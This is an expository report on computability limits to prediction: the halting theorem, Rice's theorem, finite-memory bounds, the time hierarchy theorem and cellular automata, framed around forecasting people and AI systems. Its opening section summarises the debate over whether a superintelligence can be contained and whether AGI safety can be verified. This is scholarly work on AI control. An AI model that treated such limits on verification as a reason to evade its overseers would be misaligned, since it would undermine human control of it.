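# Undecidability and the limits of predicting people and machines

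## What does it mean to predict an agent?

Undecidability is a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that deals with what step-by-step methods can and cannot do. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single method answers every question in the class correctly. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) proved that certain questions about the future behaviour of computing machines are undecidable. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial fact about what programs compute.

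AI systems are programs, and many scientists describe human thought as a kind of computation. A mathematical limit on predicting what programs do might therefore limit how well anyone can predict what an AI system or a person will do. Some hold that undecidability makes complex agents unpredictable in principle. Others hold that it rules out only a universal method, one that would work for every possible program, and does not limit forecasts about particular agents.

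Both views have recent defenders. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that limits inherent to computing make it impossible to totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that no method can certify that a Turing-complete AGI is safe on all possible inputs. An AGI is Turing-complete if, with unlimited memory and time, it could carry out any computation that any computer can. By contrast, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the containment argument to Rice's theorem, which concerns procedures that must work for every program, and denies that the sweeping conclusion follows from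 it.

An agent is anything that acts, whether a person or a program. Every forecast of an agent's behaviour has a Predictor, the person or program that makes it, and a Target, the agent it is about.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

In these results, "method" means an algorithm, which is stricter than the everyday sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions. An algorithm consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Followed without error, they produce the desired result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow them with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four conditions. The second condition, which matters later in this report, excludes any procedure that gives the right answer whenever it finishes but sometimes runs forever.

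Turing made this informal idea mathematically exact by analyzing how a clerk calculates. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Turing reasoned that such a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance (he asked his readers to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting). The person also needs only a finite number of states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk's next step depends on the current state of mind and the symbols in view.

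A Turing machine is that clerk stripped to essentials. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, and it scans one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The first machine in Turing's paper prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. With the words Left and Right in place of the digits, its complete instructions are these:

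| State | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | one square right | 2 |
| 2 | nothing | one square right | 3 |
| 3 | Right | one square right | 4 |
| 4 | nothing | one square right | 1 |

The skipped squares have no use in so simple a machine; in more complicated ones they hold rough notes.

Turing then turned such tables into strings of letters, and the strings into whole numbers. The number for this machine is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. This encoding lets one machine take the description of another as its input. Turing used it to design a universal machine, which can produce the same output as any Turing machine by working through a description of that machine's instructions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. This helps a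 Predictor, because a single device can imitate every Target that has a written description.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever an algorithm can do. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. Church independently arrived, in the same year as Turing, at a definition that looked quite different but picked out the same class of functions. The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem because the everyday notion of a mechanical method has no formal definition, and Turing conceded that arguments for it must in the end appeal to intuition. Logicians nonetheless accept it very widely. It is needed here to get from a proof that no Turing machine can perform some task to the conclusion that no algorithm can.

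The thesis is about people who calculate by rote. It does not cover everything a brain does or everything that happens in physics, although later writers have attached its name to claims about both. Applying a theorem about Turing machines to human beings therefore requires a further premise.

### Four things one may want to predict

Suppose the Target is a program that repeatedly outputs either Left or Right. The question of whether it is predictable is ambiguous, because a Predictor may have any of four goals.

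The most obvious is the exact next action. For the alternating machine this takes no effort: after Left comes Right.

A Predictor may instead want to know whether the Target will ever do a particular thing, such as output Right. Take a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and outputs Left if the number is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5) and Right if it is not. Predicting the next output takes only routine arithmetic. But the program will eventually output Right if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that conjecture, proposed in 1742, resisted proof for more than two and a half centuries. Watching the program could in principle show that it outputs Right, but no number of Lefts would show that it never will. Turing proved that no machine can answer this kind of question, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, for all machines.

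For many purposes, the probability of an action is enough. Suppose the program tosses ten fair coins before each output and chooses Right only when all ten land heads. Nobody can be certain of its next output, but the probability of Left is 1,023 in 1,024. Probabilities also depend on what the predictor knows. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Someone who knows only this should give a ball drawn from urn C a one-third chance of being black. The chance rises to one half for someone who also knows that A holds white balls, and to certainty for someone who knows that both A and B do. Two Predictors with different information can likewise assign different probabilities to the next Left without either having made a mistake.

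Finally, a Predictor may care only about the outcome the Target brings about, not the steps on the way. Suppose each Left or Right steers a delivery robot at a fork in a corridor, and many routes lead to the post room. Someone who knows that the program reliably gets the robot there can predict where it will end up without knowing which way it will turn at the next fork. Knowing the next turn for certain, however, may not be enough to predict the destination.

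Success at one of these tasks therefore does not guarantee success at another. Anyone who argues that complex agents are unpredictable has to specify which of the four tasks they mean. Undecidability in its original form bears most directly on the "ever" question.

### Three kinds of access

The Predictor's success also depends on whether it has the Target's source code, a record of the Target's past behaviour, or a copy of the Target to run.

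Source code is the written program, like the table of four states above. It fixes what the program will do in any circumstances, but a reader still has to work out the consequences. The Goldbach program shows that even a few lines of code can have consequences that generations of mathematicians have failed to work out. The code alone does not determine even the next action. The Predictor also needs what Turing called the complete configuration: the contents of the tape, the scanned square and the current state. Someone who has the alternating machine's table but does not know its current state cannot tell whether Left or Right comes next.

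An outside observer has a record of an agent's past behaviour, which is usually what people have of one another. Suppose the record shows a thousand outputs alternating between Left and Right. The alternating machine would produce this record, and so would a program that alternates for a thousand outputs and then repeats Left forever. Infinitely many programs fit any finite record but differ in what they do next. Records still support probabilistic predictions. Laplace observed that if a coin has landed heads more often than tails, this alone gives some reason to suspect a hidden cause in the coin that favours heads. He added that past throws no longer help if someone changes the coin at every throw. Likewise, past behaviour may no longer help predict a Target that an engineer has modified or a person whom experience has changed.

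A Predictor that has a copy of the Target can run it ahead of time and see what it does. Having the Target's code and complete configuration amounts to having a copy, since the universal machine can run them, but a Predictor may instead have a sealed copy whose code it cannot read. The Predictor can restart a copy and try it in situations the original has never met, which a record does not allow. The copy gives a correct forecast of the next action only if it starts in the same state as the original and receives the same inputs, including coin tosses. The forecast is useful only if the copy finishes before the original acts. Running a copy of the Goldbach program is no better than watching the program itself for finding out whether Right will never appear.

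### Why determinism is not enough

A system can follow strict rules and still be unpredictable. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Turing machines are deterministic in a similar way, on a small scale. Turing's paper covers only what he called automatic machines, whose configuration completely determines each move. It sets aside "choice machines", which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice.

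Laplace gave the classic picture of determinism as predictability. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all of this. To such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it a demon. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three powers the demon needs. It must know the true law by which the system changes, know the system's exact starting state, and be able to calculate the state at any later time as fast as it likes.

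Suppose the Left/Right program stores a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the Predictor doesn't know its exact starting value. At every step the program replaces *r* with 4*r*(1 − *r*), then outputs Left if the new number is below one half and Right otherwise. No step is random. Started at 0.300, the program outputs Right three times, Left three times, then Right, then Left. Started at 0.301, it gives the same first seven outputs, but the eighth is Right. An error of 0.001 in the starting number therefore makes the forecast wrong by the eighth step, and a smaller error would only delay this. The Predictor can still give probabilities, because from almost any starting number the program outputs each word about half the time in the long run.

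Not knowing the true law can be worse. Frigg and colleagues use the same formula as a slightly mistaken model of a fish population, whose true law differs from it by at most 0.005 in any one step (on a scale from 0 to 1). They took 1,024 possible starting values, close together, and followed them under both laws. The two resulting probability distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four simulated weeks. After eight, they had almost nothing in common, so a forecaster using the mistaken law would have expected the wrong outcomes and judged the actual one unlikely. A small error in the law matters far less for the alternating machine, because its rule does not magnify small differences.

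Even with the right laws and good data, a prediction can be hard to calculate. Laplace's main example was the return of Halley's comet. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut had the law of gravity and good observations, but he still needed "immense calculations" to account for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace reports that Clairaut predicted the comet would be closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759 and that observation confirmed this, but the comet actually reached that point on 13 March.

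Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) calls the demon a straw man, since two pages later Laplace uses the gap between it and us to explain why we need probability. That seems a fair reading of the essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that for finite agents inside the world, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all". An agent can also be predictable without being deterministic. The program with ten coins is not deterministic, but anyone who bets on Left will almost always win.

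Most real Predictors lack all three of the demon's powers to some degree, and most of their failures have nothing to do with undecidability. The theorems concern a Predictor who has a program's code and complete configuration, and therefore the exact law and the exact starting state, along with any finite amount of time and memory. Such a Predictor can find out what the program outputs at any given step, such as step one million, by running it. But whether the program will *ever* output Right is a question about infinitely many steps. If it never does, running it for a finite number of steps cannot establish that.

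## What do the halting theorem and Rice's theorem prove?

The halting theorem proves that no method a machine could follow can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This applies to running the code, reading it and reasoning about it, and any method nobody has thought of yet. A Predictor can still often get the right answer for a particular program by reading its code. For example, a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will never stop.

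### The halting theorem

Turing's 1936 result is about whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, and his paper never uses the word "halt". The version about stopping is easier to prove, and its name, the "halting problem", probably comes from lectures the logician Martin Davis gave in 1952.

Suppose there is a perfect Predictor, H, that takes two pieces of text, a program *p* and an input *x*. H always finishes and always correctly outputs "stops" if *p* eventually stops when it runs on *x*, and "runs forever" if it doesn't.

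Since a program is a piece of text, it can serve as the input to a program, even to itself. There is nothing paradoxical about this, as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. Anyone who had H could write a new program, D, that works as follows:

1. D takes the text of a program *p* as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether *p* stops when it runs on its own text.
3. If H's verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.

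When D runs on its own text, H gives a verdict in step 2 on whether that same run will stop. If the verdict is "stops", D loops forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. The verdict is wrong in both cases, but we assumed that H is never wrong, so H cannot exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument because of a picture. List all programs down the side of a table and their texts along the top, and fill in what each program does with each text (the entries here are invented):

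| Program | On A's text | On B's text | On C's text | On D's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **stops** | runs forever | stops | stops |
| B | stops | **runs forever** | stops | runs forever |
| C | runs forever | runs forever | **stops** | stops |
| D | runs forever | stops | runs forever | **?** |

D's row reverses every entry on the diagonal. The last entry would have to be the opposite of itself.

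A programmer can build D in the same way from any program offered as a halting Predictor, even one that nobody claims is perfect. If the Predictor gives a verdict about D running on D's own text, the verdict is wrong, for the reasons above. If the Predictor never finishes, D is stuck at step 2 and runs forever, and the Predictor has failed to report this. So every candidate has at least one failure that a programmer can write down explicitly. D is always longer than the candidate because it contains a complete copy of it.

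### Rice's theorem

The Predictor also cannot have a method that tells, for every program, whether it ever outputs Left. Suppose such a method, L, existed. To find out whether *p* stops on *x*, we could write a new program W that first runs *p* on *x*, suppressing anything *p* would output, and then outputs Left. W outputs Left exactly when *p* stops on *x*, so we would learn whether *p* stops from L's answer about W. We would only have to give L the text of W, not run W, which might take forever. L would therefore solve the halting problem, and since no method can do that, L cannot exist.

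This kind of argument, called a reduction, shows that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another. Rice's theorem applies the same reduction to every semantic property, meaning any property of what a program computes, that at least one program has and at least one lacks. We can assume that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property (if it has it, we use the opposite property instead). We then choose a program *b* that has the property, and W runs *p* on *x* silently before behaving exactly like *b*. If *p* stops, W computes the same thing as *b* and has the property, but if *p* runs forever, W outputs nothing and lacks it. A method that could tell whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

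Whether a program computes squares is a semantic property, and so is whether it runs a payroll correctly. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) gives the example of a strange-looking program that may or may not check C++ syntax correctly. No general method can determine whether a program does this. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction in their containment argument, replacing "outputs Left" with "harms humans".

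Rice's theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself, such as whether a program contains the word "Left", which a simple text search can determine. Checking the code can even settle a semantic question for some programs, because a program with no instruction that outputs Left will never output it. The theorem rules out only a check that settles the question for every program, including those that contain the instruction but may never reach it.

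Rice's theorem also doesn't cover facts about how a program runs. Two programs can compute the same thing even if one takes three steps and the other three thousand, so the number of steps is not a fact about what they compute. Running a program for five steps shows whether it stops within five steps. Whether it outputs "Left" within the first million steps is decidable in the same way, though larger limits can require a great deal of computation.

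### For every method, some program

The halting theorem proves that for every method there is a program on which it fails. It does not prove that there is a program on which every method fails. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the second is false. For any single program and input, one method can always answer "stops" and another can always answer "runs forever". Each is one line long, and one of them is right about this case. The Goldbach program from the previous section either will or won't output Right at some point, so one of these two methods is a correct Predictor for it, although nobody knows which.

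A method that never errs but sometimes answers "don't know" can always be improved. Valmari picks a case that such a method can't settle, then builds a second method that gives the right answer for that case and otherwise copies the first. Turing's proof shows that the second method has an unsettled case too, so a third method can settle that one, and so on without end. Every such method therefore leaves infinitely many cases unsettled, but each of those cases is settled by some other method.

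One-line answers can be combined into a correct look-up table for all programs up to any fixed length, because there are finitely many such programs. But Valmari also proves that a Predictor that settles every case up to a given length must be at least about that long itself. Suppose a Predictor is never wrong, always finishes, and gives a definite verdict on every program of up to *n* characters. We can then write a program that goes through all programs in order of length, runs to completion each one that the Predictor marks as stopping, and stops at the Predictor's first "don't know". This program stops, and by then it has completed every stopping program of up to *n* characters. It cannot have completed a run of itself inside itself, so it must be longer than *n* characters. Apart from the Predictor, its parts have a roughly fixed length, so the Predictor must be at least *n* characters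 long, minus a constant.

A correct one-line answer is also of little use to someone who has no reason to believe it, and a proof cannot always supply that reason. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, mention a result that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel: for some computations, we can neither prove nor refute that they stop. This follows from the halting theorem. Suppose a set of axioms never proves anything false and can prove "this program runs forever" whenever that is true. A machine could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually either see the program stop or find a proof that it never does. The halting theorem rules out such a machine. So for every set of axioms that proves nothing false, there is a program that runs forever but that the axioms cannot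 prove runs forever. As before, the program depends on the axioms, since stronger axioms may settle that program but will fail on another.

The halting question can be undecidable even for a single fixed program whose code anyone can read. The universal machine, U, takes the description of a program *p* and an input *x*, and stops exactly when *p* would stop on *x*. A method that could tell for every input whether U stops would therefore answer every halting question, which the halting theorem rules out. The same is true of an interpreter for an ordinary programming language, if it had unlimited memory. So when someone invokes undecidability against forecasts of a particular Target, it isn't enough to reply that the theorem is about all programs and the Target is only one.

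In U's case, the program is fixed and the input varies, and a one-line answer is still correct for each single input. Not every program is like U. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) notes that the halting problem is decidable for Turing machines with only two states and two symbols. So anyone who applies the theorem to one particular Target has to show that the Target can imitate arbitrary programs and that the question covers all the inputs it might receive.

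### What waiting can confirm

As with the Goldbach program's outputs, waiting can confirm that a program stops but not that it runs forever. A class of questions is semi-decidable if some method confirms every "yes" and never gives a false "yes", though it may run forever when the answer is "no". "Does this program stop?" and "Does this program ever output Left?" are both semi-decidable.

This holds even if the question covers infinitely many inputs. To find out whether a program outputs Left on *some* input, we can run it for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input leads to Left, the search will eventually find it.

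No method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one existed, a Predictor could run it alongside the program itself and wait for whichever finished first, which would solve the halting problem. A Predictor can confirm some cases. If a deterministic program returns to a complete configuration it has been in before, it will repeat the same steps forever. But a program can also run forever without repeating a configuration, as the Goldbach program will if the conjecture is true, because its numbers keep growing.

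Valmari describes a method for testing whether a program halts. It runs the program for up to 9^(9^*n*) steps, where *n* is the combined length of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program stops, "no" if a configuration repeats, and otherwise gives no answer. Nobody could use the method, because the limit is about 2 × 10^77 steps for a length of two characters, and it would still leave infinitely many cases undecided.

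A Predictor who wants to know whether a Target will ever do something unwanted can confirm that it will by watching for long enough. Confirming that it never will, which is usually the reassuring answer, requires an argument about the code, and no method finds such an argument for every Target that never does it.

### Speed, randomness and permission to err

A faster computer doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof allowed H any finite amount of time. With more speed, a Predictor can confirm more of the programs that stop, but it still doesn't know how long to run the others before concluding that they never will.

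For each program length, there is a time after which any program of that length still running will run forever. This is because only finitely many programs have that length, so there is a longest running time among those that stop. Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, call a limit of this kind a critical time. But no algorithm can compute the critical time from the length, or even a number guaranteed to be larger, because a Predictor could then solve the halting problem by running a program for that long and checking whether it had stopped.

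Coin tosses don't help a method that has to be reliable on every question. Suppose a method that tosses coins gave the right verdict in every case with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary program could work through longer and longer sequences of tosses until sequences with a combined probability above one half had led to the same verdict. That verdict would have to be right, so the program would solve the halting problem without tossing any coins.

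Allowing mistakes changes more, depending on how many are allowed. A method that fails in only finitely many cases is impossible, because a finite list of corrections would make it perfect. A method that fails infinitely often, but rarely, is still possible.

### How common are the hard cases?

D is a contrived program, and a result by Hamkins and Miasnikov seems to confirm the hope that only contrived programs cause trouble. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), they prove that a fast method settles the halting problem for a share of *n*-state Turing machines that approaches 100% as *n* grows. Their machines start at the left end of the tape, and a machine that tries to move left from the first square falls off the tape, which ends the computation.

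The proof treats a machine's table of instructions as filled in at random. If *n* is large, the machine will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first steps, and in a new state it is equally likely to move left or right. It therefore moves like a walker who tosses a coin before every step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walker will sooner or later fall off the edge of the tape. Half of all machines fall off on their first move, and nearly another eighth on their third. The method is to run each machine for at most *n* steps and check whether it has stopped or fallen off.

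So the typical machine is predictable because it breaks down before it does anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that the argument fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, an equally common definition, and they call this "unsatisfactory". For such tapes, they could decide the halting problem for only about 13.5% of machines, those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. Whether it can be decided for almost all of these machines was still unknown when Bienvenu and colleagues wrote in 2015.

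Similar effects occur in ordinary programming languages. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005), in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, study BF, a minimal language with eight one-character commands, whose only rule of grammar is that square brackets must match. The brackets in a long random string of these characters almost never match. If a string with unmatched brackets counts as a program that never stops, a method that only checks the brackets is almost always right. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", because the proof succeeds for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of prediction.

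Among valid BF programs, however, the share of hard cases never shrinks to zero as programs get longer. A programmer can begin any program with a loop that the machine will skip and put any valid code inside it, which produces a vast number of longer programs that all behave like the original. Köhler and colleagues show that if the original is *m* characters long, these copies make up at least 1 in 8^(*m*+2) of all valid programs of any sufficiently greater length. A method that fails on D also fails on all of D's copies, so hard cases make up at least that share. The share may still be tiny. If D were 100 characters long, this argument would guarantee only about one hard program in 10^92.

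Köhler and colleagues then prove two results for every language with this copying property. First, there is a single error rate above zero that every method reaches or exceeds at infinitely many lengths. Second, for any error rate above zero, however small, some method stays within it at infinitely many lengths. That method starts from a guess about what share of cases stop, for instance 30%. It runs all cases of a given length side by side until 30% have stopped, then declares that the rest will run forever. If the true share is between 30% and 31%, at most about 1% of its verdicts are wrong. One of the guesses from 0% to 100% must be that good at infinitely many lengths, but the proof does not show which guess or which lengths, so the second result is less useful than it sounds.

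Randomness has a small effect here. Bienvenu and colleagues study languages whose shortest programs are longer than those of any other language by at most a constant. They prove that, for these languages, every method that doesn't use randomness has an error rate that stays above some positive number at all large lengths, though the number depends on the method. A procedure that tosses coins has some chance of producing a Predictor whose error rate comes arbitrarily close to zero at certain lengths. This advantage disappears if the Predictor may give no answer but must never be wrong. Even when coin tosses and mistakes are allowed, no method keeps its error rate close to zero at all large lengths.

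Calude and Stay instead ask how likely a program is to stop at all if it hasn't stopped by a certain time. Assuming a computable probability distribution over running times, they show that one can compute a waiting time after which this probability is as small as one likes. But under any such distribution very long times are improbable, whatever programs actually do, so the result comes mostly from the assumption. They support the assumption with a theorem that late stopping times are rare among all possible times. That theorem concerns when a program might stop, and it does not show that a program still running at that point is unlikely to stop.

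They acknowledge practical problems. The waiting time depends on the choice of universal machine, which can be designed to make it very small or enormous. In the theorem about late stopping times, the waiting time also grows exponentially with the length of the program. They cite a 3,484-bit program for testing Goldbach's conjecture. By their formula, the theorem would apply to it only after a number of steps with about 2,100 digits.

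How common hard cases are depends on how a language encodes its programs, although the halting theorem holds regardless of the encoding. Valmari illustrates this with an imaginary language, SpaciousC++, which is identical to C++ except that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could write everything in it that they can write in C++, but almost all of its programs would be trivial to predict. By contrast, for real C++ without comments, with unlimited memory and input from a file, he proves that any method that never errs must leave at least some fixed share of cases unsettled at all large sizes. He left out comments because they make up so much of the typical long C++ program that they might have distorted the result.

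Even within one language, how reliably a method can predict halting can depend on what input the programs receive. Suppose a compiler ignores everything after the end of a program. Most long files then consist of a short program followed by junk. If the programs receive no input, Valmari shows that a look-up table of short programs can make the failure rate as low as one likes. But if each program runs on its own text, the junk becomes part of the input, and there is a fixed failure rate above zero that every method reaches at infinitely many lengths.

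So neither "almost all programs are predictable" nor its opposite is true of programs in general. Both kinds of theorem count every text of a given length equally, but the programs people write and run are a tiny and very unusual selection of those texts. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in every language of the concise kind they study, the share of programs that stop keeps fluctuating as the permitted length grows, without approaching a limit.

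## What limits remain when time and memory are finite?

The halting theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The halting problem is decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, but working out the answer can take far longer than anyone can wait. The remaining limits are therefore mostly on the time and memory available for the computation.

### Machines with finite memory

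Suppose a deterministic machine has *n* bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, including the record of which instruction comes next. Suppose also that it receives nothing from outside once it has started. The machine has at most 2^*n* possible states, and its current state determines the next. If it is still running after 2^*n* steps, it has been in 2^*n* + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state has occurred twice. The machine will therefore repeat the same steps forever.

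A Predictor can therefore find out whether this machine halts by running a copy for 2^*n* steps. If the copy hasn't stopped by then, it never will. The same run shows whether the machine ever outputs Right, because by then the copy has been in every state it will ever reach. The alternating machine from the first section needs only 2 bits for its four states if it sends its words out instead of storing them on a tape. It returns to state 1 after 2^2 = 4 steps.

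The Goldbach program needs more memory as its numbers grow, so on a finite machine it eventually runs out. Whether it outputs Right before then is decidable, but the answer covers only even numbers up to some limit, so a "no" would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Most real machines are not closed. They receive messages or sensor readings, so they can return to an earlier state and then do something new because the next input is different. A Predictor can still find out whether *any* sequence of inputs leads to Right. It lists the states that one input can lead to, then those that two inputs can lead to, and so on until no new states appear. The list never has more than 2^*n* entries.

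A memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible states, which quickly becomes too many to check. A memory of 300 bits holds only about 37 characters of ordinary text, yet it has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80. A computer performing a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps by now, fewer than the 2^119 states of a 119-bit memory. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that arguments based only on a machine's finiteness may not mean very much. His example was a machine with a million two-state parts, or 125 kilobytes, whose number of possible states has about 300,000 digits. Checking everything that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could do on inputs of limited length is also a finite task, but one too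 large to be practical.

Some machines do take 2^*n* steps, such as a counter that starts at zero, adds 1 at every step and outputs Right when it runs out of digits and returns to zero. But anyone who reads the counter's code can tell what it will do and when. So 2^*n* is the most steps the guaranteed method can need, and a particular machine may be much easier to predict.

The guaranteed method also needs more memory than the Target has, since the Predictor must store a copy of the Target's state and count the steps. Another method might need less, but no general Predictor can fit inside the machines it predicts and leave memory to spare. If one could, a programmer could build a machine that used the Predictor to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

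### The time hierarchy theorem

Running a program is a reliable way to find out what it does within a given number of steps. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that no general method can be much faster than running the program in every case. Their time hierarchy theorem uses the diagonal argument again, with a limit on the number of steps.

A time limit can depend on the length of a program's text, for instance *T* = *n*³ steps for a text of *n* characters. Another program can always determine whether a program *p*, given its own text as input, outputs Left and stops within *T* steps. It sets a counter to *T*, simulates *p* one step at a time, subtracts 1 from the counter after each step, and answers no if the counter reaches zero before *p* stops.

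Suppose a faster Predictor, F, always answered correctly in at most half of *T* steps. A programmer could then write a program, C, that works as follows:

1. C takes the text of a program *p* as its input.
2. C runs F to find out whether *p*, running on its own text, outputs Left and stops within *T* steps.
3. If F's answer is "yes", C outputs Right and stops. If the answer is "no", C outputs Left and stops.

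When C runs on its own text, step 2 takes at most half of the permitted time. The rest of C's work takes little time by comparison if the text is long enough, and the programmer can always lengthen it with comments. C therefore finishes before the deadline, and it outputs Right if F answered "yes" and Left if F answered "no". F is wrong in both cases, so no such F exists.

The proof works only against fast Predictors. If F takes longer than *T* steps, C misses the deadline and F can correctly answer "no". The argument rules out any F that leaves C enough time to finish, not just one that runs within half of *T*. A year later, F. C. Hennie and Stearns proved a sharper form. For any limit *T* that is at least *n* and that a machine can compute within about *T* steps, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time proportional to *T* × log *T*, but not in a time whose ratio to *T* approaches zero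 as inputs get longer. The factor log *T* comes from the extra steps needed to imitate a program while counting its steps. In some models closer to ordinary programming languages, the gap shrinks to a constant factor.

So any general method for finding out what a program outputs within *T* steps must sometimes take about as long as the program itself. The proof gives only C and its lengthened copies as examples, and doesn't show how common such cases are. A special method may be much faster for one program or a large family of programs. For example, the millionth word of the alternating machine is Right because a million is even, and nobody has to run the machine to know that. As with the halting theorem, the result applies to a particular Target only if that Target can imitate arbitrary programs, and here it must do so without slowing them down much. It is not obvious that a person can,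 although the physicist Seth Lloyd has used the theorem to argue about human decisions.

The theorem's limit applies to the number of computation steps, not the time they take, so a Predictor whose computer is a thousand times faster than the Target's can run a copy of the Target and get the answer before the Target does.

But a very large time limit can be short to write down. The number 10^30 has only 31 digits, so "What does this program output within 10^30 steps?" is a short question that could take 10^30 steps to answer. The theorem implies, without any unproved assumption, that no general method can answer all such questions in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. However, nobody has proved a matching theorem for methods that toss coins and may err with a small probability. If F tossed coins, so would C, and F might be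 reliable only about programs that don't toss coins. Still, few complexity theorists expect coins to help much.

### Computational irreducibility

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some programs have no shortcut, but its examples are as contrived as D. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many simple systems, including many in nature, have no shortcut either. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after *t* steps requires running all *t* steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call this definition somewhat loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allows irreducible systems some "superficial reducibility", and the line between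 that and a real shortcut is not well defined.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step all cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number:

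| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Over two steps, a cell's original value reaches it twice, once through each neighbour, and the two contributions cancel. After two steps, the cell is therefore 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1 at the start. By the same reasoning, its value after four steps depends only on the two cells four places away, its value after eight steps on the two cells eight places away, and so on. A Predictor can therefore skip ahead in powers of two, and it can cover a million steps in seven jumps because a million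 is the sum of seven different powers of two. A cell's value after a million steps depends on 2^7 = 128 cells of the starting row, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Running the automaton step by step would mean updating about a trillion cells.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated than Rule 90. A cell copies its left neighbour if both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. But the contributions no longer cancel. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and continues with no obvious pattern. Nobody has found a formula that skips ahead, as there is for Rule 90, or proved that none exists. Rule 30's irreducibility is therefore a conjecture, supported mainly by failed attempts to find a shortcut.

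Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to translate the machine and its tape into a starting row, which has a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side. At first the imitation seemed to need exponential time, so that *t* steps of the machine might take about 2^*t* steps of Rule 110. Even a Predictor who could skip far ahead in Rule 110 might then not learn the machine's output any sooner than by running the machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that polynomial time is enough, and in 2006 they proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

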